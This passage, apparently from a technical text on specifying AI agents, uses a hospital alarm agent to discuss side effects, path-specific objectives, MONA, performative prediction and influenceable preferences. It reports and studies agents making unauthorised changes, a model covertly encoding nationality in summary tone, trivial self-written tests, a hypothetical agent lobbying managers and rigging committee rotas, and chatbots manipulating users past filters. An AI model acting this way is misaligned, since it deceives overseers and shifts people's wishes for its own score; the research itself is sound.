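Current agents still cause side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 office tasks and found changes that the user had not authorised in 15.2% of runs. Such changes occurred in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal, so a hospital that recorded only whether its agent finished the job would miss them. Ambiguous instructions made unauthorised changes more likely, but the rate was still 8.4% on tasks where the instructions were clear and the trap came from relationships in the data.

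According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied this problem in language-model agents by evaluating them. Others add guards, such as a filter that blocks tool calls whose effects are hard to reverse. A third approach is to penalize particular kinds of conduct during training. *RLVP* (2026) penalizes agents for breaking rules such as "read before you mutate" and rewards them for completing the task. Agents trained only on outcomes learned the tasks but broke the rules. Adding the penalty brought violations close to zero and kept task success high. On a benchmark that a small model could rarely solve, the penalty still cut harmful actions about sixfold.

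Rules of this kind suit a correctness argument because they concern only the agent's own actions. The engineers can put them directly into S, a program can check them, and nobody has to estimate a baseline. But someone has to know beforehand which actions cause the damage. A program can easily detect that the agent changed a record without reading it, but nobody can tell from a log which of a hundred false alarms made a nurse give up.

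### Have no incentive to affect it

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt would leave the nurses' response out of the agent's calculations altogether. A *path-specific objective* counts only the effects of an action that do not pass through the delicate part of the world. If U is the agent's utility, Z the delicate part and ā a default action, the agent scores an action *a* by

U(a, Z = Z(ā))

This is the utility that *a* would bring if Z developed as it would have under ā. There is then no path from the decision through Z to the score, so the agent gains nothing by changing Z.

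In their simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. It can earn 1 by taking a long route or 10 by taking a short one, but a person is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. With a path-specific objective, the agent calculates its reward as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent uses the short route, because it adapts to changes in Z even though it has no reason to cause them.

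Suppose the hospital scores the agent on the share of ward alarms for which a nurse arrives in time with the right equipment. The default is the old monitor's plain alarm, which nurses answer 85% of the time. The other figures are invented.

| What the agent does | Nurses respond | They bring the right equipment | Actual result | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds a plain alarm | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
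| Adds a short, accurate note | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Adds a note that exaggerates the danger | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Sends constant updates, each with a chime | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.77 |

If the hospital scores the agent on actual results, it will exaggerate. The path-specific score always uses the default response rate of 0.85, so exaggerating brings no advantage over an accurate note. But the same calculation hides the harm done by constant updates. The agent chooses them because they improve the equipment figure, and the nurses who stop responding cost it nothing. The objective has removed the agent's reason to exploit the nurses' response and also its reason to protect it. (A non-conflicting controller at least has to leave the assumption possible to satisfy.)

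Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this danger and say their method is safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that an agent that isn't trying to change it is unlikely to harm it. They compare this to a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure but survives careless handling. They also tried their method in the simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues built. It slowed the drift in readers' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated readers became more interested in whatever they saw.

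The nurses' response isn't stable in this sense, since false alarms can wear nurses down without anyone intending it. The wording suits the staffing rule better, because there the score itself rewards the harm. The hospital could calculate the wage bill as if its managers had kept the rule, so the agent would save nothing by persuading them to drop it. Some of the agent's rotas might still weaken the managers' support for the rule by accident.

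Someone again has to set a baseline by estimating what Z would have been under the default action. Experiments on the real system generally can't isolate these effects over more than one step. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted default policy, assuming some natural rate of change, or freezing Z at its present value.

Engineers can also cut some of the paths through the nurses and keep others. *The Veto Variable* (2026) observes that the usual incentive test can't separate honest influence from manipulation, since both pass through what a person observes. It proposes a narrower test. We imagine that the agent's conduct no longer affects what the person observes. If the agent would still gain by altering those observations directly, it has an incentive to manipulate. On the ward, the engineers could cut the path through the wording of notes but keep the paths through false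 alarms and chimes. The constant updates would then score their actual 0.63, and the accurate note would score 0.68, the same as the exaggerated one. This works only if the engineers can tell how much of a change in the nurses came from the wording and how much from the noise.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains the agent to maximise only the reward for its current step. To keep the agent from being short-sighted, an overseer adds approval to this reward for actions that seem likely to be useful later. The researchers prove that such an agent has no incentive to control later states, whereas ordinary training creates an incentive to control all of them. They tested the method on a language model that wrote test cases for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests that bad code could pass. With MONA, the model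 scored lower on its own tests, but its code did better on separate, more thorough ones.

In the ward's version, the head nurse might approve each change to thresholds or messages, and the agent would get no reward for what happens to the staff's habits by spring. The agent would still have an incentive to manipulate her into approving. She also has to base her approval on her judgement of the plan, not on its results. When the researchers based approval on the outcome of a simulated loan decision, the model learned to use the tone of its summary to covertly signal the applicant's nationality to the simulated decision-maker.

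### Where the requirements come to rest

Moving a statement out of W creates a new obligation. Let N be the claim that nurses respond. If N is a requirement on the agent, the engineers need a second correctness argument to support it:

W′, S′ ⊢ N

S′ contains the rules that implement the duty, and W′ contains the facts those rules rely on. If the agent can change one of these facts, the engineers face the original problem again and need a third argument. The same is true if they replace N with a weaker duty.

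Suppose the hospital tells the agent not to lower the response rate by more than four points compared with the old monitor. To find out what the old monitor would have achieved, the hospital keeps an old monitor running on a second ward. This assumes that the agent doesn't affect the second ward. But the agent proposes rotas, and it could make its own results look better by comparison by sending the slowest nurses there. The hospital therefore forbids it to propose rotas for that ward and sets the rota software to reject any it submits. Now the argument relies on the software's settings, which an administrator might change after reading a persuasive message from the agent.

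Proofs about AI systems can have the same gap. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five goals in strict order of priority: deferring to people, preserving access to its off switch, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing its task. The fourth adapts attainable utility preservation to agents that can't observe the whole state of the world. Nayebi proves that people can expect to be no worse off with this agent, assuming the overseer is *vigilant*, which means switching the agent off whenever the available evidence favours doing so. (The proof also assumes that switching the agent off at the outset does no harm on average.) On the ward, the overseer would be the head nurse. If the agent behaved well for months, she might stop checking it, so even an honest agent could make the vigilance assumption false.

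The chain has to end in facts the agent can't change, because it can't go on for ever and can't loop back on itself unless each link relies only on what happened in earlier shifts. The hospital could end it by giving the agent no connection to the second ward's systems and no way to contact anyone who works there or sets its rotas. Engineers would still have to verify this, but they would be checking accounts and cables instead of predicting what people will do after reading a message.

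The past is harder for the agent to influence, because no agent can change how nurses responded before it arrived. The hospital only has to keep a copy of the records where the agent can't edit them. However, the 98% figure comes from those records, and an agent judged against it is penalized 0.13 for an illness it didn't cause. The 85% figure is a fairer comparison, but the hospital has to estimate it while the agent is running, using staff and data that the agent may be able to influence.

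## Describing how the world responds to the agent

The hospital can also keep the nurses' response among its facts but change the fact from "a nurse who hears the buzzer responds in time" to "nurses respond at a rate that falls as false alarms rise". The agent can still affect how often nurses respond, because it affects the number of false alarms. But if the new statement is right, the agent cannot change how the response rate depends on the number of false alarms.

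A *response model* describes how the world changes depending on how the machine behaves. Jackson advised engineers to describe the world as it will be once the machine is installed, and a response model does this for every version of the machine they might install.

### The argument with a response model

So far, we have assumed that the agent on the ward detects every arrest. In practice, it misses some because of background noise if its threshold is low, and raises more false alarms if the threshold is high. Suppose the engineers can choose between three settings, A, B and C, where A has the highest threshold and C the lowest.

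With *f* for the number of false alarms per shift, the engineers' response model is:

response rate = 0.98 − 0.004 × *f*

Let M stand for this formula together with two facts about each setting, the share of arrests it detects and the number of false alarms it causes. The correctness argument is then:

M, S ⊢ R

M and S together determine how many nurses respond, because that depends on the setting, which S fixes. S can still meet Jackson and Zave's conditions, because it mentions only the threshold and the buzzer, which the agent controls. It doesn't need to mention false alarms, which the agent can't recognise when it causes them.

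### Three settings compared

The figures below are invented, for a ward that is quiet enough and always has a nurse on duty. An arrest there gets a timely response if the agent detects it and the nurse responds. For setting A, the chance of this is 0.99 × 0.78 = 0.772.

| Setting | Arrests detected | False alarms per shift | Predicted success, rate fixed at 0.98 | Real response rate | Real success |
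|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 50 | 0.970 | 0.780 | 0.772 |
| B | 96% | 10 | 0.941 | 0.940 | 0.902 |
| C | 90% | 2 | 0.882 | 0.972 | 0.875 |

Engineers who treat the 98% from old records as fixed will choose A, which seems to beat the 90% requirement by seven points. Once A is running, nurses respond in time to only 77% of arrests. Only B meets the requirement. C would fail even if nurses answered 98% of alarms, because it raises no alarm for one arrest in ten.

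Measuring the response rate again does not change the engineers' choice of A, whatever rate they find, because their calculation multiplies all three detection shares by the same fixed rate. Under A, the hospital measures a rate of 0.78. When the engineers use this in place of 0.98, the predictions become 0.772 for A, 0.749 for B and 0.702 for C, so they choose A again.

The new measurement corrects the prediction for A, but the hospital still makes the wrong choice. It now knows that the ward is failing, but judging by its figures, no setting can do better than 77%, so it might reasonably conclude that the nurses are the problem.

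### Evidence on alarm fatigue

Clinicians call the loss of response to frequent alarms *alarm fatigue*. For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time in a children's hospital* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours and reviewed 5,070 alarms. Among the clinical alarms, 87.1% in intensive care and 99.0% on an ordinary ward required no action. Nurses took longer to respond when the same patient had set off more needless alarms in the previous two hours, with response times rising across three groups (under 30, 30 to 79, and at least 80 needless alarms). The study was observational, so a heavier workload could explain some of the delay.

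A larger study from the same hospital complicates this result. In *Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms in a Children's Hospital*, Bonafide, Localio and colleagues (2017) analysed 551 hours of video covering 38 nurses and 100 children. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms required action. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers found no association between response time and the number of needless alarms a nurse had faced in the previous two hours. But the median response time was 6.1 minutes in the second hour of a shift and 14.1 minutes in the eighth. It was 5.5 minutes if the patient had already had an alarm that required action, and 10.7 minutes otherwise.

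Laboratory experiments can vary the alarms directly. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), students responded to alarms while doing another task. About 90% of them responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true, and most of the others responded to all alarms or to none. Nurses can't be matching their responses to the share of true alarms exactly, because they would then ignore almost every alarm on a ward where 99% are needless.

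These studies make it plausible that needless alarms reduce response, but they don't support a linear decline or a slope of 0.004. The hospital studies measured exposure over two hours, whereas habits may take months to form, and they measured delay rather than the share of responses within a time limit. Nurses in the 2017 study reached alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for other alarms, so they respond differently when they can tell alarms apart. The ward has a single buzzer, so its nurses can't tell alarms apart by sound, and a hospital that introduced a second sound would need a new response model.

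### Stable and optimal models

Machine-learning researchers call the same problem *performative prediction*. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) define a prediction as performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

They represent the world's response by a *distribution map*, D(θ). Here θ stands for the parameters of a predictive model, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using that model. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on a data point z, its *performative risk* is:

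PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Changing θ therefore changes both the predictions and the data used to judge them, so a model can be good in two senses. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk of all models. A *performatively stable* model has the lowest loss of any model on the data that it produces itself, so retraining on those data returns the same model.

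On the ward, θ is the setting and the loss is the share of arrests without a timely response. The table shows how successful each of the three settings would be with nurses who had become used to that setting or to one of the other two.

| Nurses are used to | Success with A | Success with B | Success with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.772** | 0.749 | 0.702 |
| B | 0.931 | **0.902** | 0.846 |
| C | 0.962 | 0.933 | **0.875** |

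Only the bold figures last, because nurses adapt to whichever setting is in use. B is optimal because it has the highest bold figure. A is stable because it has the highest figure in its own row. B is not stable, because if the hospital started with B and chose again from its new data, it would expect 93.1% from A and switch.

Optimal and stable models can differ even when retraining converges. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a model predicts a coin flip from a feature X that is either 1 or −1. The coin lands heads with probability ½ + μX + εθX, and the model predicts ½ + θX. If μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, training without accounting for the model's influence gives θ = 0.1, but using that model raises the coin's real bias to 0.12. Retraining gives 0.12, then 0.124, and converges to μ/(1 − ε) = 0.125, where the prediction is accurate. The optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.167. That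 model overstates the bias, which is really about 0.133, but has a lower average loss than the stable model because it makes the coin easier to predict.

### When retraining settles down

Whether repeated retraining reaches a stable model depends partly on how strongly the world responds. Perdomo and colleagues call a distribution map *ε-sensitive* if, for any two models θ and θ′:

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

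W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. A small ε means similar models produce similar data.

Their theorem also requires the loss to be *β-jointly smooth*, meaning its slope with respect to θ changes at most β times as fast as θ or the data, and *γ-strongly convex*, meaning it curves upwards everywhere by at least γ. If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is 0.5, ten rounds leave less than a thousandth of the original distance.

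If any one of these premises is false, retraining can fail to converge. In one example, the outcome is 1 if the model predicts less than ½ and 0 otherwise. Retraining makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists. Responses can also change abruptly at a cutoff in practice. Schools in Wisconsin, for instance, give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff.

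*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) shows that γ/β is also the exact limit beyond which convergence is no longer guaranteed for gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps instead of refitting it completely. In the paper's experiments, deploying after every data point generally worked better when the world responded weakly, and collecting more data between deployments worked better when it responded strongly.

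They also give an example in which the stable model is optimal. A navigation service predicts the length of a trip, and a shorter prediction attracts more drivers, who slow the traffic. Suppose the trip normally takes 30 minutes, rain adds 10, and each minute the prediction rises above 30 shortens the trip by a quarter of a minute. The stable prediction on a rainy day is 38 minutes, because a prediction 8 minutes above normal keeps enough drivers away to cut the trip from 40 minutes to 38.

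More generally, Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. Neither result guarantees a good choice for the ward. For a fixed response rate, predicted success is the detection share times a constant. That function has no curvature, so γ is zero and the bound is infinite. Retraining on the ward does converge, but to A.

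### Recent results on finding stable models

Two papers from 2026 remove the assumption that the world responds weakly. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) study *no-regret* algorithms. These update a model round by round, and any excess in their average loss over that of the best single model in hindsight shrinks towards zero. They prove that picking at random among all the models such an algorithm produces gives an approximately stable mixture. They assume nothing about how people respond. In the example where retraining alternates for ever, refitting to all past data at each round makes the models gather around ½, which is also the optimum.

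Getting close to stability can take many deployments. For convex losses, the guaranteed gap from stability shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds, so a gap of 0.001 takes about a million rounds, ignoring constants. The method in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) takes about *d* log(1/δ) rounds, where *d* is the number of parameters and δ the permitted gap. With one parameter and a gap of 0.001, this is about seven rounds, again ignoring constants. The method repeatedly cuts away part of the space of possible models, then works out how often to use each model it tried. It requires a convex loss, because for some non-convex losses every mixture is far from stable. If the older premises hold and εβ/γ is at most 1, the developer can replace the mixture with the average of its models.

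A hospital could manage seven deployments but not a million. However, reaching stability faster would only bring the ward to A sooner. On the data produced by any mixture that sometimes used B or C, using A all the time would look better than the mixture, so always using A is the only stable choice. A also has the lowest real success of the three. Farina and Perdomo acknowledge that stable solutions have the highest performative risk in the worst cases, and the ward is one of those cases.

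### Why the data do not reveal the better setting

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares stable models to echo chambers. The developer can confirm that a model is stable by collecting data while it is in use and checking that no other model fits that data better. To confirm that the model is optimal, the developer would have to know what data the other models would produce in use.

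At setting A, the hospital always observes 50 false alarms per shift and a response rate of 0.78. A constant rate of 0.78, 0.98 − 0.004*f*, and 0.88 − 0.002*f* all fit this observation. Under the last model, B would achieve only 0.96 × 0.86 = 0.826 and miss the requirement. More months at A would make the estimate of 0.78 more precise but wouldn't help the hospital choose between these models.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide the effect of changing a model into *learning*, which means doing better on the present data, and *steering*, which means moving the data to where a lower loss is possible. (Steering can also change what people want, which raises a different problem.) If the hospital replaces A with B, success first falls from 0.772 to 0.749, because B detects fewer arrests and the nurses are still used to A. It then rises to 0.902 as they regain confidence, but the data from A show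 only the initial fall.

### The same problem in economic policy

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace concern about such effects to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that publishing an economic forecast changes the economy and so invalidates the forecast. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that some forecast can still come true after publication if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. Like a stable model, such a forecast is accurate once people have reacted to it, but the outcome may still be bad.

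Robert Lucas applied a related argument to government policy in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Economists compared policies using statistical models with coefficients estimated from past data. Lucas objected that those data came from decisions people made while expecting a particular policy. When the policy changes, people change how they decide, and the coefficients change too. This objection is now called the *Lucas critique*.

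The relationship between inflation and unemployment is the standard example. In past data, higher inflation often went with lower unemployment. A government that treats this relationship as fixed may keep inflation permanently high to create jobs. Firms and workers then come to expect the inflation and build it into wages and prices, and most of the gain in employment disappears. The hospital likewise measured the nurses' 98% under one policy for sounding alarms and used it to judge another.

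Lucas wanted economists to model people's decisions, starting from things that a policy doesn't change, such as preferences and the available technology. On the ward, the engineers could model how nurses judge an alarm from their experience of earlier ones, and derive the response rate from that. This might predict behaviour under new settings better than a line fitted to a few rates, but it still relies on nurses judging alarms in the same way. If the hospital announces that it has replaced the agent with a better one, nurses may start trusting the buzzer again despite its past false alarms, and the response rate will change before the number of false alarms does.

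### Estimating the response

To estimate a response model, the hospital has to vary what the agent does. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-step method by Lin and Zrnic. The developer deploys a range of models and records the responses, fits a response model to the records, and then uses it to choose the model with the best predicted result. The response model can have *statistical error*, which comes from having too few observations, and *misspecification error*, which comes from fitting the wrong kind of formula.

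Statistical error is serious on the ward because B passes narrowly. With 96% detection, nurses must respond to at least 93.75% of alarms, and the model predicts 94%. B would fail if there were an eleventh false alarm per shift, which would lower success to 0.899, or if the slope were just over 6% steeper than estimated. The hospital needs about 36,000 alarms to distinguish 94% from 93.75% by two standard errors. At ten alarms per shift and three shifts per day, that takes more than three years, and longer if some nurses respond much more reliably than others.

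Misspecification can remain even with unlimited data. If the hospital tries only A and C, it finds response rates of 0.78 and 0.972, and a straight line between them gives 0.94 for B. But nurses may lose most of their patience over the first few false alarms, after which their response rate levels off. The rate at B might then be 0.90, which would make success only 0.864. Both curves fit the data from A and C. The hospital can guard against this error by planning for the worst response model within some range of the best estimate, as a method by Xue and Sun does. If the slope could be as steep as 0.005, B's guaranteed success is 0.893, so none of the three settings would be good enough.

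The agent's own choices can also make causes hard to separate. If it always adds an urgent note for the sickest patients, and nurses reach those patients sooner, the hospital can't tell from its records whether the note or the illness was the reason. Kehrenberg and colleagues call this a lack of *coverage*. The hospital could solve it by adding the note for a random half of comparable patients.

The basic theory leaves out the time people take to change their habits. The distribution map gives the eventual response to a model, whatever people experienced before it. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe extensions in which the response also depends on the past, including one where a fixed share of the population adapts at each step. Suppose the nurses' response rate moves a tenth of the way towards its eventual level each week. If the hospital introduces A when the rate is 0.98, success is still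 90.2% after four weeks, so a hospital relying on a one-month trial would approve A even though success eventually falls to 77%. If the hospital switches to B after that fall, success is even lower a week later, at 76.4%, and takes 40 weeks to reach 90%.

Other changes on the ward can hide or imitate the agent's effect. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for whether a model's predictions change the data. The test replaces the predictions with a pattern that reverses at regular intervals, and checks whether the data change differently when the pattern reverses. In the paper's simulations, longer intervals made real effects easier to detect, but the test wrongly detected an effect in up to 20% of runs where the predictions had none. A hospital could alternate between settings in the same way to separate the effect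 of false alarms from that of winter illness, but the intervals would have to be long enough for habits to change.

Such trials put patients at risk, because setting A leaves more than a fifth of arrests without a timely response. The hospital should avoid trying it merely to complete a curve. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that collecting data on how people respond to a range of deployed models can be expensive or unethical, and they know of no real-world dataset that contains it. Most experiments add an assumed response to existing data. Perdomo and colleagues, for example, used real credit records but simulated how applicants would change their finances. Such experiments can show that an algorithm works for the assumed response, but not how real people respond.

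### Behaviour that nobody has observed

A response model based only on the number of false alarms leaves out the effects of everything else about the agent's behaviour. Ten false alarms spread across the ward might make nurses slightly slower everywhere, while ten from one restless patient might teach them to ignore that bed. The formula gives 0.94 in both cases. The hospital could add the number of alarms per bed to the model, but an agent that writes messages and proposes rotas can vary its behaviour in many ways that no formula includes.

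Even for the variables it includes, the formula is reliable only within the range the hospital has tried. It predicts a response rate of zero at 245 false alarms per shift and −0.22 at 300. A negative rate is obviously wrong, but a prediction of 0.96 for five false alarms could be just as wrong without anyone noticing.

Searching for the best predicted behaviour makes these errors more dangerous. For example, ten untried ways of running the alarms might each have a real success rate of 0.88, with the response model equally likely to be 0.03 too high or 0.03 too low for each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one prediction is 0.91 is then 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. Engineers who pick the highest prediction will therefore almost certainly believe they have met the 90% requirement when they haven't. An agent that searches thousands of combinations is even more likely to find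 a case where the model is badly wrong.

The engineers can limit this by using S to keep the agent within the range where they have evidence. S could fix the threshold at setting B, cap the alarms from any one bed, and allow only messages whose wording the hospital has tested. To try another setting later, the engineers can start with a small change in a limited trial and wait for habits to settle before adding the new range to M. These limits may rule out a better way of running the alarms because no one has tested how nurses would respond to it.

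## When the agent can change what people want

The ward's requirement has so far stayed the same, including the time limit for a response to count as "in time". But the managers can change that limit, and the agent can write to them.

Suppose the limit is two minutes and the ward is using setting A, under which only 77% of arrests get a timely response. The agent repeatedly tells the managers that two minutes is unrealistic for a busy ward, and they raise the limit to four. If nurses answer 92% of alarms within four minutes, and the agent still detects 99% of arrests, the success rate becomes 0.99 × 0.92 = 91%. The ward now meets its 90% requirement, although no nurse reaches a patient any sooner.

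Checking the domain assumptions won't reveal this, because W can stay true throughout, whereas an agent that empties the ward makes W false. The new limit even makes one assumption easier to satisfy, because "a nurse who hears the buzzer responds in time" uses the same definition of "in time".

The agent could also change the requirement without changing anyone's mind. Suppose a staff committee decides whether to accept the system, and the agent's rotas keep putting the committee's strictest members on duty during meetings. The members who vote will then be more lenient than the committee as a whole that the hospital appointed.

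### The written requirement and the wish behind it

Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019), in *Superintelligence Safety*, warn that engineers often confuse a requirement with its representation. On the ward, the requirement is what the managers want, which is represented by a sentence containing "90%" and a time limit. The agent can change what the managers want while the sentence stays the same, or get them to rewrite the sentence.

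Development teams often freeze a specification and ask stakeholders to approve it, but Jureta (2017), in *What Happens to Intentional Concepts in Requirements Engineering*, points out that this doesn't freeze what the stakeholders want. He argues from ten years of building software products, not from a study. Wishes can expire before the system is running, and early wishes are partly guesses about something nobody has used. For example, few people in 1995 could have said whether they wanted one button or two on the front of a smartphone.

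The theory offers little help here. In the formulations that Kaindl and Ferdigg review, stakeholders' goals are given, and engineers look for plans that satisfy them. Kaindl and Ferdigg propose extending the theory to goals that an AI system sets for itself, but the ward case requires extending it to stakeholders' goals that the system changes.

### Whose wishes count, and when

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant can't satisfy both requests, so it has to choose between them, and the hospital faces the same choice with its managers.

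It could hold the agent to the wishes the managers recorded at the start. The agent would then gain nothing by talking them into a longer limit, and everyone would know what the engineers had promised. But the managers could not correct a mistake. If new medical evidence showed that two minutes was too slow, the agent would still work to the old limit.

Using the staff's present wishes would let them correct the agent. They are responsible for the ward now, so it seems wrong to overrule them in favour of what they thought two years ago. But under this approach, the agent does better if it changes their wishes to ones that are easier to satisfy.

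Managers' later wishes are better informed, because they know more about the system after a year with it. But the agent also has that year to influence their judgment, and any objections they drop during it are not counted.

The hospital could instead use the wishes the managers would have had without the agent. This allows for new medical evidence and changes of taste while leaving out the agent's influence. But nobody can observe those wishes, so the hospital has to estimate them, just as it had to estimate how nurses would have responded under the old monitor. The hospital also loses the benefit of anything true the managers learned from the agent.

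### Reward functions that the agent can influence

Carroll and colleagues express these choices mathematically. The Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent, has states, actions, probabilities for what happens next, and one reward function for the agent to maximise. Their *dynamic reward* version adds a set Θ of cognitive states. A cognitive state θ covers whatever affects how a person judges events, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, and the agent's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

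Let r(θ, t) be the reward that a person in cognitive state θ would assign to what happens at step *t*. If θₜ is the person's actual state at step *t*, and θ_H is the final one, the four choices become:

| Wishes that count | Carroll and colleagues' name | What the agent maximises, on average |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Initial reward | Σₜ r(θ₀, t) |
| At each moment | Real-time reward | Σₜ r(θₜ, t) |
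| At the end | Final reward | Σₜ r(θ_H, t) |
| Without the agent | Natural shifts reward | Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ if the agent does nothing) · r(θ, t) |

In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or leave him alone. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and leaving him alone returns him to his natural state. He judges the two actions differently in each state:

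| Bob's state | Leave him alone | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the system acts three times. If each step is scored by his wishes at that moment, leaving him alone scores 3 × 10 = 30, while showing him conspiracy theories every time scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. The system therefore converts him. Over *H* steps, leaving him alone scores 10*H* and converting him scores 100*H* − 200, so conversion scores higher when *H* is 3 or more.

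Judged by Bob's final wishes, converting him scores better than leaving him alone even with a single step, because the converted Bob approves of his conversion. Leaving him alone scores better when judged by his starting wishes, by 30 to −300, and also when judged by the wishes he would have had without the system. But if Bob had already been a conspiracy theorist when the system first met him, satisfying his starting wishes would have meant keeping him one, and drawing him back in if he later lost interest by chance. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*.

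Judging the system by a person's initial wishes can also give it a reason to change that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, although the life would make him miserable. His assistant can motivate him to try. By the standard of his original ambition, the assistant should motivate him and keep encouraging him, even after he comes to rate each step at −10. The wishes he would have had without the assistant give the same result, because he would have kept the ambition. Similarly, managers who initially demand a one-minute response might get it from an exhausted staff and regret asking.

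Carroll and colleagues compare four more rules:

- *Constrained real-time reward* uses present wishes but requires the person's wishes to develop exactly as they would have without the agent.
- *Myopic reward* counts only the current step.
- *Privileged reward* uses one cognitive state that the designers have chosen as the right one.
- *ParetoUD* (UD for "unambiguous desirability") considers only behaviour that every cognitive state the person could reach rates at least as highly as the agent doing nothing. From this it picks behaviour that can't be improved for one state without making it worse for another.

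The next table shows what each rule recommends for Bob, Derek, and Diana. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer could nudge her to exercise. She dislikes nudges when she is tired but welcomes them once she has energy.

| Rule | Bob, starting natural | Derek | Diana, starting tired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Leave alone | Encourage | Leave alone |
| Real-time | Convert | Leave alone | Nudge |
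| Final | Convert | Encourage | Nudge |
| Natural shifts | Leave alone | Encourage | Leave alone |
| Constrained real-time | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Myopic | Leave alone | Encourage | Leave alone |
| Privileged | Depends on the state chosen | Depends on the state chosen | Depends on the state chosen |
| ParetoUD | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |

Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but nudge Diana. Diana's payoffs are the same as Bob's, so no formula that uses only the payoffs can do both. Privileged reward can treat them differently, but only if someone decides in advance to judge outcomes by what the natural Bob and the energetic Diana want.

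Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight rules either risks influence that people wouldn't want or is so cautious that it prevents the agent from acting in many settings. They already assume that the designers know every reward function and how each one changes, so better data would not remove this trade-off.

Changing how far ahead the agent plans doesn't remove it either. Planning only two steps ahead protects Bob, because converting him brings no gain until the third. But clickbait brings an immediate gain and loses a website its readers' trust later, so a recommender is more likely to avoid it if it plans further ahead. Carroll and colleagues also study simple cases in which the agent can change someone's wishes once, irreversibly. They prove that if the changed person's average reward per step can exceed the best average available without the change, an agent that uses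 present wishes will make the change whenever it plans far enough ahead.

### Evidence from recommenders and chatbots

Two years earlier, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to measure such changes before anyone deployed the system. They trained a model on simulated users' past choices and used it to predict how preferences would develop under a new recommender. They then compared the predicted preferences with users' starting preferences and with the preferences users would develop if a recommender showed them items at random.

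The next table gives the average total score across 1,000 simulated histories. Each column shows the score of the items users chose under a different set of preferences, and higher is better.

| Recommender | Preferences it produced | Starting preferences | Preferences under random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, penalised for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

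The long-term recommender looks best when judged only by what users like now. Judged by their starting preferences, the items had slightly negative value. The penalty lowered the first score by about 30% and greatly improved the other two. These results show that such a recommender can shift preferences, but not how often real ones do, because the researchers built the simulation so that users with certain preferences were more predictable and easier to engage. The penalty also discourages harmless changes, since the two reference points don't cover every change that users might welcome.

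Williams and colleagues, whose chat model learned to manipulate simulated users, also tested a setting closer to the managers' decision. In it, users were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. The researchers call this setup unrealistic but argue that a model could learn to single out the few real users who would react that way.

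Their attempts to prevent manipulation worked poorly. Mixing safety examples into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, yet it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

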